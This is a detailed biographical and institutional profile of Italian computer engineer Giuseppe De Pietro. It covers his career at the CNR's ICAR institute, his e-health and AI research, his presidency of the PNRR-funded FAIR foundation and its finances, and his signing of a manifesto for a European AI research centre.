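# Giuseppe De Pietro: career at Italy's National Research Council and presidency of the FAIR foundation

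## Who is Giuseppe De Pietro, and how did he come to direct a CNR institute?

Giuseppe De Pietro is an Italian computer engineer who spent more than thirty years at the National Research Council (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche, CNR), the public body that runs research institutes across Italy. From September 2014 to March 2024 he directed its Institute for High Performance Computing and Networking (ICAR). His importance to Italian AI research comes mostly from his presidency of the FAIR foundation, which manages a partnership of universities, research bodies and companies. Italy funds the partnership through its National Recovery and Resilience Plan (PNRR).

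### The CNR and its institutes

The CNR is Italy's largest public research body and works in nearly every field. It has seven departments, ranging from earth-system science to the humanities. One covers engineering, information technology, energy and transport, according to CNR's *Approvazione del Piano di attività per il triennio 2019-2021* (2019), the three-year plan the board adopted that December. The departments choose where to invest, and the institutes do the research. Each institute has a director and a headquarters, and may have local units in other cities, which the CNR calls either UOS or secondary sites, depending on the document. The council also has a formal duty to give scientific support to policy decisions, which helps explain why De Pietro's CV contains so much work for ministries.

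ICAR is a computing institute named for high-performance computing, which uses many processors together on calculations too heavy for an ordinary machine, but its present interests are wider. The menu of ICAR-CNR's *People* page lists three thematic areas: artificial intelligence, data science, and the "internet of things" together with cyber-physical systems (equipment that software controls through sensors). The institute groups its staff by three sites, in Naples, Palermo and Rende.

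ICAR's headquarters is in Rende, a town in the province of Cosenza in Calabria. The CNR's decree on De Pietro's 2019 appointment calls the institute ICAR "di Rende (CS)", while the council's publication database, CNR's *DE PIETRO, GIUSEPPE*, lists him under the "Sede Secondaria Napoli", the secondary site in Naples. He ran the Naples unit before he became director of the whole institute.

CNR researchers have three ranks, of which level I is the highest. A ricercatore (researcher) is at level III and a primo ricercatore (literally "first researcher") is at level II, as the CV of a Naples colleague, Esposito (2025), shows. A dirigente di ricerca is at level I. This title is usually translated as "research director", which is misleading because a dirigente di ricerca need not direct an institute. The rank comes with a permanent post. Directing an institute is a separate, fixed-term job, and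 whoever takes it leaves the permanent post for the length of the term.

### From fellow to director

De Pietro graduated in electronic engineering, with a specialisation in computing, from the University of Naples Federico II in 1988. In 1990 he joined the CNR's institute for research on parallel computing systems (Istituto per la Ricerca sui Sistemi Informatici Paralleli) as a grant-funded fellow, and in 1993 he became a researcher (ricercatore) there. Parallel computing, which high-performance computing depends on, splits one calculation into pieces that many processors handle at the same time. These dates come from his own *Curriculum Vitae Giuseppe De Pietro*, which lists no doctorate and no occupation for the two years after his degree.

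In 2002 De Pietro moved to ICAR and became a primo ricercatore, after nine years at level III. Esposito, the Naples colleague, spent about twelve years at that level. De Pietro headed the Naples unit from 2005 to 2014. An old ICAR-CNR staff page, *De Pietro Giuseppe*, lists him in Naples as "Senior Researcher", presumably the institute's English for primo ricercatore.

De Pietro's CV is undated, and he wrote it while he was director, so an entry marked "to date" runs only to some point after September 2014. He gives his rank as primo ricercatore from 2002 to date, but by March 2019 the CNR listed him as a dirigente di ricerca, one level higher. Either he was promoted after he wrote the CV or he never updated the line. Neither document gives the date of the promotion.

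Neither De Pietro nor ICAR describes how the CNR chose him in 2014, but his second appointment is much better documented. In April 2018 the CNR's president opened a selection for the director of ICAR, and the notice appeared on 15 May in the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, the Italian state's official journal. On 12 February 2019 the CNR's board voted to appoint De Pietro for four years. He accepted in March, declared that he had no legal incompatibility with the post, and asked for unpaid leave from his research job, as Italian law requires of public employees who become institute directors. On 1 April the council's director general, Giambattista Brignone, signed the decree, CNR's *Dott. Giuseppe De Pietro*, which made him director from that day.

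The job was full time, under a private-law contract, with fixed pay of 80,482.63 euros a year before tax and a further sum that depended on results. The CNR sorts its institutes into three pay bands, and ICAR was in band B. The decree shows that De Pietro kept his post through a public selection, but it does not list any other candidates or give reasons for the board's choice.

If his first term also lasted four years, it ended in September 2018, while the selection was still under way, and he must have stayed on for about six months under some interim arrangement. ICAR-CNR does not mention this in *De Pietro*, its profile of him, and treats September 2014 to March 2024 as a single directorship.

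After his second term, De Pietro stayed on as acting director. On 30 March 2023, the day before the four years ran out, the CNR named him "Direttore f.f." of ICAR (*Dott. Giuseppe DE PIETRO*, 2023). The abbreviation stands for *facente funzioni*, "performing the functions", and means that he would do the job until the council made a regular appointment. He seems to have spent his last year in charge in this role. Another acting director, Maurizio Urso, then held the post until the board appointed Fabio Martinelli, a cybersecurity researcher at the CNR. The institute announced Martinelli's arrival on 5 November 2024 (ICAR-CNR, *Appointment Of Fabio Martinelli As Director Of The ICAR Institute Of CNR*, 2024). Going by these dates, ICAR went about nineteen months without a regular director.

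It is harder to say what changed at the institute under De Pietro. His profile gives the dates of his directorship but not what he did as director, and the CNR's acts deal with his appointment and pay. The CNR rewrote its statute in 2018 and its rules of organisation in 2019. Under one three-year plan, it began rationalising its institutes and their local units and made artificial intelligence one of eight large strategic projects. By the time Martinelli took over, ICAR-CNR described its work as ranging from AI and cyber-physical systems to data science and quantum computing. De Pietro was director during much of this, and he co-wrote papers on quantum computing with ICAR colleagues in those years, but this does not show that he set the institute's direction. Comparing its staff, budget and projects in 2014 and 2024 would be a better test, but neither the institute nor De Pietro offers such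 a comparison.

### Teaching and government work

From 1999 to 2013, De Pietro also taught computer architecture (*Calcolatori Elettronici*) and programming to engineering students at two Naples universities, Federico II and Parthenope. ICAR-CNR calls him a former "Professor" at Federico II and does not mention Parthenope, while his own CV uses the looser term *docente* (teacher). Since he was a permanent CNR researcher throughout those years, he was more likely a visiting lecturer than the holder of a chair.

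De Pietro's work for government began with a consultancy from 2006 to 2008, when he advised the ministry for reform and innovation in public administration on how to spread new information technology in e-government. From 2010 to 2012 he assessed projects in computer architectures, office automation, networks and software for the Ministry of Economic Development, which supports company research. He says he evaluated them before funding, during the work and after it. In 2012 and 2013 he sat on a joint commission of the CNR and DigitPA on technological innovation and e-government. DigitPA was then the state agency for digitising public administration.

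Three further posts were still running when he wrote the CV:

- From 2013 he was the Italian member of the e-Infrastructure Reflection Group, in which national delegates advise on the computing, network and data facilities that European researchers share. Italy's ministry for universities and research nominated him.
- From 2012 he chaired the board of eHealthNet, a consortium company behind a public-private laboratory for health-care software.
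- From 2014 he had a seat on the board of CeRICT, the regional competence centre for information and communication technology in Campania, which links public research with companies.

He represented the CNR in both eHealthNet and CeRICT, so he may have given up those two roles when he left the directorship. ICAR-CNR mentions all three posts without dates, so it is unclear whether he still holds any of them.

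This advisory work gave him long practice in judging other people's research projects, sitting on boards that bring together public bodies and companies, and dealing with ministries. None of it was described as AI work, but running a foundation that manages public research money requires much the same experience.

### After the directorship

De Pietro kept his ties with ICAR after 2024. ICAR-CNR now lists him as a research associate in Naples, a status for people who work with an institute while holding a post elsewhere. The CNR's database has two of his papers from 2025, both with Esposito among the co-authors.

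The same ICAR profile lists him as an adjunct professor at the College of Science and Technology of Temple University in Philadelphia. It gives no dates for the appointment, and De Pietro's CV does not mention it, so it may have begun after he wrote the CV. ICAR has revised the profile since March 2024, because it includes the end of his directorship, but the revision may have changed only that line. He has therefore held the Temple post at some point, but it is unconfirmed whether he still does.

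His main academic post is now at Pegaso, an Italian distance-learning university also called Università Digitale Pegaso. In October 2025 a "Giuseppe De Pietro" of "Pegaso University" signed *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025). The affiliation needs checking, because a matching name and university are weak evidence that the signatory is the same person, and the ICAR profile doesn't mention Pegaso.

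A course programme from eight months earlier shows that the president of FAIR and the Pegaso professor are the same man, so the signature is his. On 13 February 2025 De Pietro spoke at a training day on generative AI at the University of Cassino, south-east of Rome. Università di Cassino's *Corso di Alta Formazione sulla Intelligenza Artificiale Generativa* (2025) lists him as full professor of computer science at Pegaso and president of the FAIR foundation's board.

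Besides holding a chair at Pegaso, De Pietro described himself as director of its Department of Information Sciences and Technologies on the title slide of his talk that day, *Intelligenza artificiale per le imprese*. The department's research combines computer science and engineering with social questions. Pegaso University's *Research Centers, Groups, and Laboratories* also lists him as scientific coordinator of the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, one of the department's two research centres. The centre is meant to build demonstrators, which are working examples of AI techniques, in fields such as medicine, education and finance, and to serve as a point of reference for companies, public offices and the university.

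Luigi Gallo, who coordinates the department's other centre, for computer vision and extended reality, holds a similar set of posts. He is a full professor at Pegaso and has been a research associate of ICAR since 2024, according to Università Digitale Pegaso's *Luigi Gallo*. He and De Pietro co-authored a 2024 clinical trial of virtual reality for pain in labour. Gallo's case shows that a Pegaso professor can also be an ICAR associate, which makes De Pietro's own combination of posts look ordinary.

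It is still unclear when he moved to Pegaso. He left the directorship in March 2024 and held the Pegaso chair by February 2025. He may well have left for the new job, but neither ICAR nor the Cassino organisers say so.

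## What has he worked on as a researcher?

De Pietro started out in parallel computing in 1990. He then worked on mobile computing, software for health services, and decision support (programs that help a doctor or manager choose between options). Most of his recent papers are about AI in health care.

### From parallel machines to mobile devices

There is little record of De Pietro's early research. In his CV, he lists parallel architectures (designs for parallel computers) first among the subjects he has published on. But his separate list of research fields includes only software architectures for e-health, decision support systems and mobile computing, so he seems to have stopped working on parallel architectures by about 2014.

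Two papers from 2007 and 2008 suggest how he got from one field to the other. Grid computing links separate computers over a network so that they can share large jobs. Pervasive computing spreads computing power through phones and other everyday devices, which people use without thinking much about the technology. In *MiPeG*, De Pietro and Coronato (2008) combined the two in middleware, the software layer between applications and the machines they run on. MiPeG brings mobile devices into a grid, takes account of the user's surroundings, keeps track of mobile users' sessions, and assigns tasks to active devices nearby.

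A year earlier, Coronato, De Pietro and Gallo (2007), in *Dynamic Distribution and Execution of Tasks in Pervasive Grids*, had described the service that assigns the tasks. The owner of a phone in the grid does not have to configure anything, and someone who submits a program does not have to choose which machines will run it. The work still involves dividing up computation, as in parallel computing, but among devices that join and leave the grid.

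### The electronic health record

Italy's regions run their own health services and built their own versions of the electronic health record (Fascicolo Sanitario Elettronico, FSE), which gathers a patient's prescriptions, test reports and discharge letters. If two regions' systems are incompatible, a doctor in Tuscany cannot open the record of a patient from Campania. To share records, the systems need a common way to find and request documents, and the documents must be in a format the receiving system can read.

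The CNR worked on both problems under an agreement with the technology department of the Prime Minister's office, which ran from May 2009 to October 2010. ICAR-CNR's *FSE1* describes two projects. One produced guidelines for a national infrastructure called InFSE, with a federated design in which each region keeps its own platform and shared services connect the platforms. The other set a standard structure for the main documents, including prescriptions, discharge letters and patient summaries, based on the international HL7 CDA standard. A joint body of the regions and autonomous provinces approved the results of both.

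The agreement in De Pietro's CV is a later one, on the "evolution and technological interoperability" of the record. It ran from July 2012 to December 2013, again with the Prime Minister's department for innovation, and its purpose was to develop InFSE further. ICAR-CNR lists this work:

- a format for the security statements that one system sends another, so that the second can decide whether to release or accept a document
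- methods for running health-record services on cloud platforms
- an update of the registry software, which dated from 2006 and had become slow
- components for monitoring patients remotely, especially those with heart disease
- a trial meant to let users in Tuscany consult documents held in the prototype systems of Calabria and Campania.

ICAR-CNR gives no figures for how well the trial worked.

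De Pietro lists the agreement among the research projects he coordinated. ICAR-CNR names no project leader, and other CNR units took part, so he may have coordinated all of it or only ICAR's share. He and nine others wrote a 152-page set of guidelines on cloud computing for the health record (2013), and he co-wrote a 2014 paper on notifying people when new medical information about a patient arrives. He and his ICAR colleague Mario Ciampi also wrote an article on the record's interoperability for Limone's *La sanità digitale* (2014), a journal issue on digital health.

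The other projects under the same heading in the CV vary more in subject. One is eHealthNet, the health-care software project whose consortium he chaired. Another developed advanced digital graphics for commerce and industry, and a third, See@me, dealt with electronic assistance for maritime workers, passengers and yachtsmen.

The CNR's work on the health record continued while he was director. ICAR-CNR's *FSE4* covers an agreement with the Agency for Digital Italy from April 2014 to September 2015, and ICAR-CNR describes another that ended in February 2024. *Fascicolo Sanitario Elettronico in Italia* (Ciampi, Esposito and colleagues, 2019), an article with De Pietro as the last of four authors, reports that by 2019 the record was active in 18 regions and held more than 263 million clinical reports. The regional systems exchanged documents through one national node, which also managed patients'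 consent. Several ministries and agencies had worked on this design with the regions, with technical support from the CNR.

However, few people used the record. Ciampi and colleagues blamed the need for each patient's explicit consent before the record could be filled, and proposed a public information campaign and extra services such as booking specialist appointments. In the doctoral thesis *Analysis And Modeling of the New Italian HIS model*, Poggiani (2025) still lists fragmentation among the problems that have limited access to Italian health data and their use in research.

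The 2019 article also shows how work on health records can lead to AI. Many of the documents existed only as PDFs, which a computer cannot easily search for a diagnosis or a drug. Ciampi and colleagues proposed using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, to identify diseases, drugs and therapies in the text and the relations between them.

### Recent work on AI

Over the next few years, De Pietro's papers dealt with that kind of problem and several others. The computer science bibliography dblp lists papers on removing personal details from Italian medical records, detecting voice disorders, analysing images of breast tissue and testing how well language models learn Italian syntax. Of his 20 most recent papers in CNR's database, from 2023 to 2025, twelve are about health care and four are about quantum computing. The rest cover subjects such as fake reviews and industrial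 furnaces.

De Pietro is not the first author of any of the 20 papers, and Massimo Esposito, his Naples colleague, co-wrote 14 of them. In this kind of research, the first author has usually done most of the work, and senior colleagues tend to be listed near the end. The list is therefore better evidence of what his collaborators work on than of what he did himself.

*Advancing AI-driven surveillance systems in hospital* (2025) is about monitoring patients in bed. Mennella, Maniscalco and colleagues outlined the person and the bed by hand in 1,487 frames from videos of bed-related actions in the public Fall Simulation Dataset. They then trained YOLOv8, a ready-made model for finding objects in images, to draw the outlines automatically. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which means they trained the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, and did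 this five times with a different fifth each time.

The model's outlines had a precision and recall of 0.98, meaning that nearly everything it marked was right and it missed very little. When it only had to draw a box around each object, both figures were 0.97. These scores are high, but the task was fairly easy because the scenes were simulated and there were only two kinds of object to find. Frames from one video also look much alike, so the scores overstate the model's accuracy unless all frames from each video were kept in the same fifth of the data. A hospital would still need to know whether the system notices a patient about to fall, which is harder than outlining a person and a bed.

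The other 2025 paper, *Multilingual multi-task quantum transfer learning*, is more experimental. In it, Buonaiuto, Guarasci and colleagues asked whether a small quantum circuit could replace the last stage of an ordinary language classifier. They used transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. They started with BERT or ELECTRA, two language models already trained on large amounts of text.

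The method has four steps:

1. The language model turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers.
2. The researchers load the list into ten qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 amplitudes, so the 768 numbers fit and zeros fill the rest. They first rescale the numbers so that their squares add up to 1, because the square of each amplitude is a probability.
3. The qubits pass through six layers of gates. Some gates rotate single qubits by adjustable angles, and others entangle the qubits, linking them in a way ordinary bits cannot be linked.
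4. Repeated measurements of the first qubit give an average that decides between two labels. Training adjusts the angles until the labels are right as often as possible.

Buonaiuto and colleagues tested this on two tasks in English and Italian. The classifier labelled sentences as grammatically acceptable or not in the first task, and film reviews or tweets as positive or negative in the second. For comparison, they trained a conventional neural network on the same 768 numbers. They ran each experiment twelve times. The table gives the average accuracy on test sentences, in per cent.

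| Dataset | BERT, conventional | BERT, quantum | ELECTRA, conventional | ELECTRA, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (English, acceptability) | 81.5 | 79.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| ItaCoLA (Italian, acceptability) | 90.4 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 (English, sentiment) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| SENTIPOLC (Italian, sentiment) | 75.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.0 |

The quantum version did slightly better on sentiment and the same or slightly worse on grammar. The largest gain was 1.5 points, and most of the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Buonaiuto and colleagues say they cannot conclude that quantum algorithms do better in general.

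They put more emphasis on the circuit's size, about 300 adjustable parameters compared with some 200,000 in the conventional network. But that network is large for the task. A plain linear classifier on the same 768 numbers needs fewer than 800 parameters, and they don't include one in the comparison. The circuit also ran as a simulation on an ordinary graphics processor, where each round of training took about twice as long as the conventional network's. The experiment shows that a small circuit can use what a language model has learned, but it gives no practical reason yet to choose one over a conventional network.

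De Pietro's part was small. According to the paper's note on contributions, Buonaiuto and Guarasci wrote the text and did the experiments and analysis, Massimo Esposito supervised, and all four authors reviewed the manuscript. The work received funding from the FAIR project, whose foundation De Pietro came to lead. Its forerunner, *Quantum Transfer Learning for Acceptability Judgements* (2024), which tried the method on Italian grammar alone, also received FAIR funding.

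### The 2024 review of ethics and regulation

The team behind the hospital-bed dataset had already written about the rules such systems need. In *Ethical and regulatory challenges of AI technologies in healthcare*, Mennella, Maniscalco and colleagues (2024) say that AI can speed up clinical work, help with diagnosis and fit treatment to the individual patient. But using it in clinics raises ethical, legal and regulatory problems, and they argue that AI will not gain acceptance or work well there without a robust governance framework. They address their recommendations to everyone who develops or introduces these systems.

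The paper is a narrative review, meaning that its four authors chose and interpreted existing literature without the fixed search rules of a systematic review. It is best read as the joint position of researchers who build such systems. De Pietro is the third author, and nothing in it can be attributed to him alone. The paper is widely cited, with 414 citations in Scopus, a large index of research papers, according to the CNR's database.

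The usual worries in this field are biased data, opaque models, patients' privacy and who is liable when an AI-assisted decision does harm. De Pietro has co-written technical papers on bias and privacy. The same four authors published a paper in 2024 on fairness in algorithms that recognise patients' movements, and he has also worked on removing personal details from medical records.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after the review, and its duties apply in stages. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale, and it requires risk management, sound training data and human oversight. A commercial bed monitor built on the group's dataset could fall under these rules. Italy's own AI law, Law 132 of 2025, leaves medical decisions to doctors and gives patients a right to know when AI is involved in their care.

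### Publications and memberships

The totals for De Pietro's publications all come from him or his institute. The author note in Limone's 2014 issue gives a total of over 150 articles, and his CV, which dates from after September 2014, gives over 160 works, including books and conference papers. ICAR-CNR's profile, revised in March 2024 or later, gives over 200 articles. That figure is probably out of date, because dblp lists 15 works for 2022 alone.

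The author note lists him as still head of the Naples unit and already an adjunct professor at Temple University, so his Temple appointment dates from 2014 or earlier.

De Pietro is a member of the engineers' association IEEE and of KES International, a research network for intelligent systems. His CV also lists a seat on the Future Technology Research Association International's board of regional directors for Europe and the Middle East. The author note and the ICAR profile mention programme committees and editorial boards, but none of the three sources names a journal, conference or award.

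## What does he do as president of the FAIR foundation, and what has he argued for?

As president of the foundation that manages the FAIR project, De Pietro chairs its board, asks the members for money after they have voted on it, and speaks for the foundation in public. He took his clearest position on AI policy in 2025, when he signed a manifesto for a European research centre.

### How FAIR works

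On 15 March 2022 Italy's Ministry of University and Research (MUR) published call no. 341, which offered PNRR money to "extended partnerships" of universities, research centres and companies. The call was to fund 14 large programmes on themes the ministry had chosen, the first being the foundations of AI. According to CNR's *Deliberazione n. 234/2024* (2024), the council took part in 14 bids and led only one, FAIR. The ministry admitted FAIR to the second phase in August, the founding members signed the foundation's deed before a notary on 22 September, and the grant decree followed on 11 October.

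MUR's project sheet, *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, lists a total cost of 122.0 million euros, of which the ministry agreed to pay 114.5 million. The budget included 45.4 million for "cascade calls", in which a partnership passes money on to outside companies and research groups.

At the launch in Pisa in March 2023, FAIR had 350 researchers from 25 partners: four research bodies, 14 universities and seven companies, among them Leonardo, Intesa Sanpaolo and STMicroelectronics. It planned to hire another 150 researchers on fixed-term contracts and 100 PhD students, according to *The newly established “Fair” foundation will manage 114 million from the PNRR* (2023) by Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research centre in Trento and one of the partners. The ministry's sheet lists 27 bodies because it also includes the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and CINI, a computing consortium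 of Italian universities. Neither appears in any of the spokes on the sheet.

As the hub, the foundation coordinates the partnership and accounts to the ministry for the money. It is based at the CNR's research area in Pisa. Ten spokes carry out the research, each with its own theme and lead institution.

| Spoke | Theme | What it is about | Lead on the ministry's sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centered AI | AI that develops together with its users | University of Pisa |
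| 2 | Integrative AI | Combining different AI methods | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Trento |
| 3 | Resilient AI | Coping with noisy, uncertain conditions | Università Campus Bio-Medico, Rome |
| 4 | Adaptive AI | Learning in changing surroundings | Politecnico di Milano |
| 5 | High-quality AI | Meeting standards for safety-critical uses | Sapienza University, Rome |
| 6 | Symbiotic AI | Cooperation between people and machines | University of Bari |
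| 7 | Edge and exascale AI | Running on small devices and on the largest computers | Politecnico di Torino |
| 8 | Pervasive AI | AI in different social settings | University of Bologna |
| 9 | Green-aware AI | Environmental cost as part of the design | University of Calabria |
| 10 | Bio-socio-cognitive AI | Imitating biological systems | Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, Genoa |

The lead of spoke 3 seems to have changed before the launch, because FBK's list of spoke cities includes one spoke in Naples and only one in Rome. The most likely replacement is the University of Naples Federico II, which was already an affiliate of that spoke. Spoke budgets were large by the standards of Italian research. FBK, for example, had 10 million euros over three years for Integrative AI, with the University of Trento as its only scientific partner. The spokes work together on shared problems, such as the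 legal and ethical design of AI systems, through seven "transversal projects".

The applicants argued in their proposal that AI had spread mainly in low-risk uses. They thought distrust was the main reason people held back from using it in health care, public administration and safety-critical industry. They proposed basic research on systems that can assess their own limits and work well with people. These are the partnership's official aims, and there is no sign that De Pietro wrote them.

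### Who runs the foundation

De Pietro was president by 10 March 2023, when Politecnico di Milano's *FAIR* (2023) named him as president of the foundation and director of ICAR. The foundation's president had called a members' assembly on 21 February to choose its auditors, according to CNR's *Deliberazione n. 65/2023* (2023), which does not name him. De Pietro therefore took office between late September 2022 and early March 2023, most likely by 21 February. It is unclear who appointed him.

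The CNR may have put De Pietro forward for the presidency. In September 2022, its president chose another institute director, Paolo Ravazzani, to represent the council on the board of RESTART, the foundation for a telecommunications partnership under the PNRR (CNR, 2022). This is only a hint about how FAIR chose its president, because RESTART is a separate foundation and Ravazzani was chosen for a board seat, not the presidency.

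De Pietro chairs the foundation's board, which has every power that the statute does not assign to another body. The board proposes what the members should pay each year, and the members' assembly decides. He therefore has a part in the proposal but cannot impose a charge on the members by himself. The assembly also chooses the auditors and sets their pay.

Marco Conti, not De Pietro, chairs the scientific and technical committee, whose members include the heads of several spokes. Conti is a CNR research director and was acting head of its institute for informatics and telematics in 2023. At the launch, he said FAIR's aims were to "make Italy a global research and innovation hub", to develop reliable and sustainable AI, and to train researchers and keep them in the country, according to *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership* on ResearchItaly, a website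 of the ministry.

Marta Rapallini is the programme manager, a title that suggests she runs the project from day to day. At the 2025 conference, she introduced the session in which research teams presented their ideas to investors.

### A request for 20,000 euros

The foundation has a management fund for costs that the ministry's grant cannot cover, and it asks its members to pay into it. Sapienza, one of the founding members, documented its payment for 2025 in Sapienza's *Contributo al fondo di gestione Fondazione FAIR* (2025), a decision of the university's board. Under the foundation's statute, the request went through these steps:

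1. FAIR's board proposed the contributions for the year.
2. The members' assembly approved the total and each member's share on 30 April.
3. The president wrote to Sapienza asking for 20,000 euros. The university registered the letter on 10 June.
4. In July, Sapienza's offices cleared the payment and proposed a research fund to cover it.
5. On 18 November, Sapienza's board authorised the payment, with all nine voting members in favour.

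Sapienza refers to the letter's author only as the foundation's president. De Pietro held that office in February and December 2025, so he almost certainly wrote the letter.

The foundation asked for 460,000 euros in all. Members that took part directly in the project owed 20,000 each, the most the statute allows in a year, and other members owed 10,000. Non-member organisations that received project money owed 5,000.

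The 460,000 euros is roughly 1.2% of the grant's yearly average of about 38 million euros (114.5 million over three years). If all 27 bodies on the ministry's sheet paid the maximum, they would raise 540,000 euros. The fund can keep an office running, but it could not pay for the research if the grant ended.

CNR noted in 2024 that the contributions would partly cover the pay of the foundation's auditors and board members, which the foundation calculated under rules the ministry had issued in October 2023. CNR did not say how much De Pietro or anyone else would receive.

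The 2024 round also shows how much the foundation depends on its members' own procedures. FAIR's board set the contribution for founding members at 20,000 euros on 11 March, and the assembly adopted it on 23 April. Delegates from eleven members, including the CNR, agreed that the foundation needed the money but did not vote because their own governing bodies had not yet approved the payment. The foundation wrote to the CNR on 30 May with a deadline of 30 June, and the CNR's board agreed on 25 June to pay 20,000 euros a year from 2024 to 2026.

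That board also recorded that the foundation may not ask public universities and research bodies to cover its losses. The CNR therefore treated its contribution as an advance payment for running costs, which the statute permits.

### The closing conference

FAIR held its general conference in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025, as the project was due to end. Fondazione FAIR's *Preliminary Agenda* has De Pietro in five sessions:

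- the opening, with Rapallini
- a debate on AI and Italy's future, which the news agency ANSA broadcast live
- a panel on industry, with the enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, and business associations
- a discussion of FAIR after the PNRR
- the closing panel, with the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi.

The agenda was preliminary, but I3P's *Six AI projects supported by the FAIR Acceleration Program 2025* (2025) reports that De Pietro did give the opening introduction. I3P, the business incubator of the Politecnico di Torino, helped six FAIR research teams prepare to pitch to investors at the conference.

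The second day focused on business, and 26 of the companies funded through FAIR's technology-transfer calls presented their projects. The projects included decision support for prescribing drugs, navigation aids for people with impaired vision, and systems for drones and rovers. The calls had distributed 11.8 million euros to companies throughout Italy, about a quarter of what the original budget set aside for cascade calls, though those calls were not meant only for companies.

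On the last morning, De Pietro and Rapallini were due to discuss FAIR's future with four professors: Pierluigi Contucci of Bologna, Concetto Spampinato of Catania, Nicu Sebe of Trento and Nicola Gatti of Milan. In *AI for the future of Italy* (2025), the Trento centre FBK reported that the conference had covered the period after the PNRR and that the foundation "continues its role as a national infrastructure". FBK did not mention any new grant or decision about how the foundation would pay for that role.

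### After the recovery plan

FAIR began on 2 January 2023 and was due to end on 31 December 2025, according to *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, a page by KDD Lab, a data-science group in Pisa whose members work on spoke 1. The ministry's calls had set a limit of 36 months. They allowed an extension only if the hub accounted for all activities and spending by 28 February 2026, according to MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1745 del 19 11 2025* (2025).

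That decree let the partnerships extend their work, spending and accounting to 30 April 2026 at the latest, and the ministry asked every hub for a new cost plan and timetable. These terms come from a letter about NQSTI, a quantum science partnership under the same call. FAIR could also have used the extra four months, but it is not certain that it did.

The ministry's payments continue after the research ends, so a hub may still have accounts to settle months later. In March 2026, FBK said in *Strong management of PNRR projects* that it had received 17 million of the roughly 40 million euros due for all its PNRR projects, of which FAIR is one. It expected the rest in September or October, without cuts.

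The foundation does not have to close when the project ends. According to Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR*, its stated purpose covers work under the PNRR and "any subsequent funding". The original proposal also made the hub's survival one of FAIR's six objectives. The partners were to draw up a set of services and a business plan, and the hub was to appoint an innovation manager. The CNR has promised the foundation 20,000 euros for 2026, but only for running costs.

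New public money is likely to be much scarcer. The research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, has pointed to 300 million euros for 2027 and 2028, according to Astrid's *Le strutture nate con il PNRR cercano una exit strategy*. The money is for 19 bodies (14 extended partnerships and five national centres) and some health initiatives. An equal split among the 19, with nothing for health, would give each about 7.9 million euros a year, around a fifth of FAIR's average under the PNRR. FAIR's actual share is unknown. Astrid's article also criticises the scheme for limiting the money to bodies that already had some.

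The foundation's position in 2026 is therefore only partly clear. Its legal purpose extends beyond the project, and at least one member has committed to paying its contribution, but it has no confirmed research grant to follow the PNRR. It is even less clear whether De Pietro is still president. The last confirmed date of his presidency is December 2025, when he opened the conference in Rome.

### The manifesto for a European centre

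Two months before that conference, De Pietro signed the manifesto that Contucci and Parisi had launched at a round table in Bologna on 9 October. Contucci and colleagues want the European institutions to create an AI research centre that is independent of "corporate or political agendas". Its first task would be foundational research into why AI systems behave as they do. They compare this research to thermodynamics, which explained the steam engine and so helped engineers improve it.

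Safety is part of that scientific programme. The centre would study how to design AI that does not harm people or cross moral red lines, either on a user's instructions or "of its own accord". It would also develop shared ways to evaluate models' capabilities and risks. The manifesto favours open-source models, but only where releasing them does not endanger the public.

Under the plan, the centre would have a small permanent staff, with visiting scientists and fellows on medium-term contracts. They would have a building to meet in and computing power that grows over time, partly by using machines Europe already has. To protect its independence, the centre would be a non-profit body with several sources of funding, rotating leadership, an outside scientific board and strict rules on conflicts of interest. A separate partner foundation would handle joint projects with companies and help start-ups.

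FAIR is a different kind of organisation, which spreads its work over 18 universities and research bodies, includes seven companies as partners and began with a three-year grant. The manifesto welcomes partnerships with industry as long as they serve the public interest, so the president of FAIR could sign it without contradicting himself, though some signatories may have meant it as a criticism of FAIR's model. He may want a permanent European centre as well as a national network.

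By signing, he publicly supported the proposal, but he may not have helped write it or agree with every clause. He signed as a professor at Pegaso, without mentioning FAIR, so his signature does not commit the foundation. It is also hard to infer much about any signatory's views from a signature alone, because the list includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun, who has dismissed that fear.

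### Regulation and catastrophic risk

By contrast, the foundation signed the earlier open letter on the EU's AI Act, but De Pietro is not among the individual signatories. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Italian AI researchers and their associations responded with the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), dated 26 November, which called on the Italian government to support clear rules for these models.

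The signatories' main argument was economic. Most large models come from big companies outside Europe, while many smaller European firms build products on them. If the law regulated only the products, the smaller firms would have to guarantee the safety of models they could neither inspect nor change. Rules for model developers would move part of that burden to the companies able to carry it. The signatories thought voluntary codes were not enough, because nobody can punish a company for breaking them. The final AI Act included binding duties for developers of general-purpose models.

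The FAIR foundation is on the letter's list of supporting institutions, and Conti and Rapallini signed by name. As president, De Pietro may well have approved the foundation's signature, but the letter does not show who made that decision, so it is better evidence of the foundation's position than of his.

The letter also mentions "existential" risks to democracy, science and work, but not to human survival. The manifesto comes closer to concerns about catastrophic AI, since it raises the possibility that a system might do harm without anyone telling it to. Neither text gives De Pietro's own estimate of that danger. The 2024 review he co-wrote is about the ethics and regulation of AI in health care, not catastrophic risk.

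None of these documents contains a statement by De Pietro on catastrophic AI risk. This is weak evidence about his views, because most of the documents are decrees, budgets and programmes, which would not normally include one. FBK and ResearchItaly quoted other people from FAIR in their reports, but not him. His remarks in the debate that ANSA was to broadcast from Rome would be a better guide to his views.
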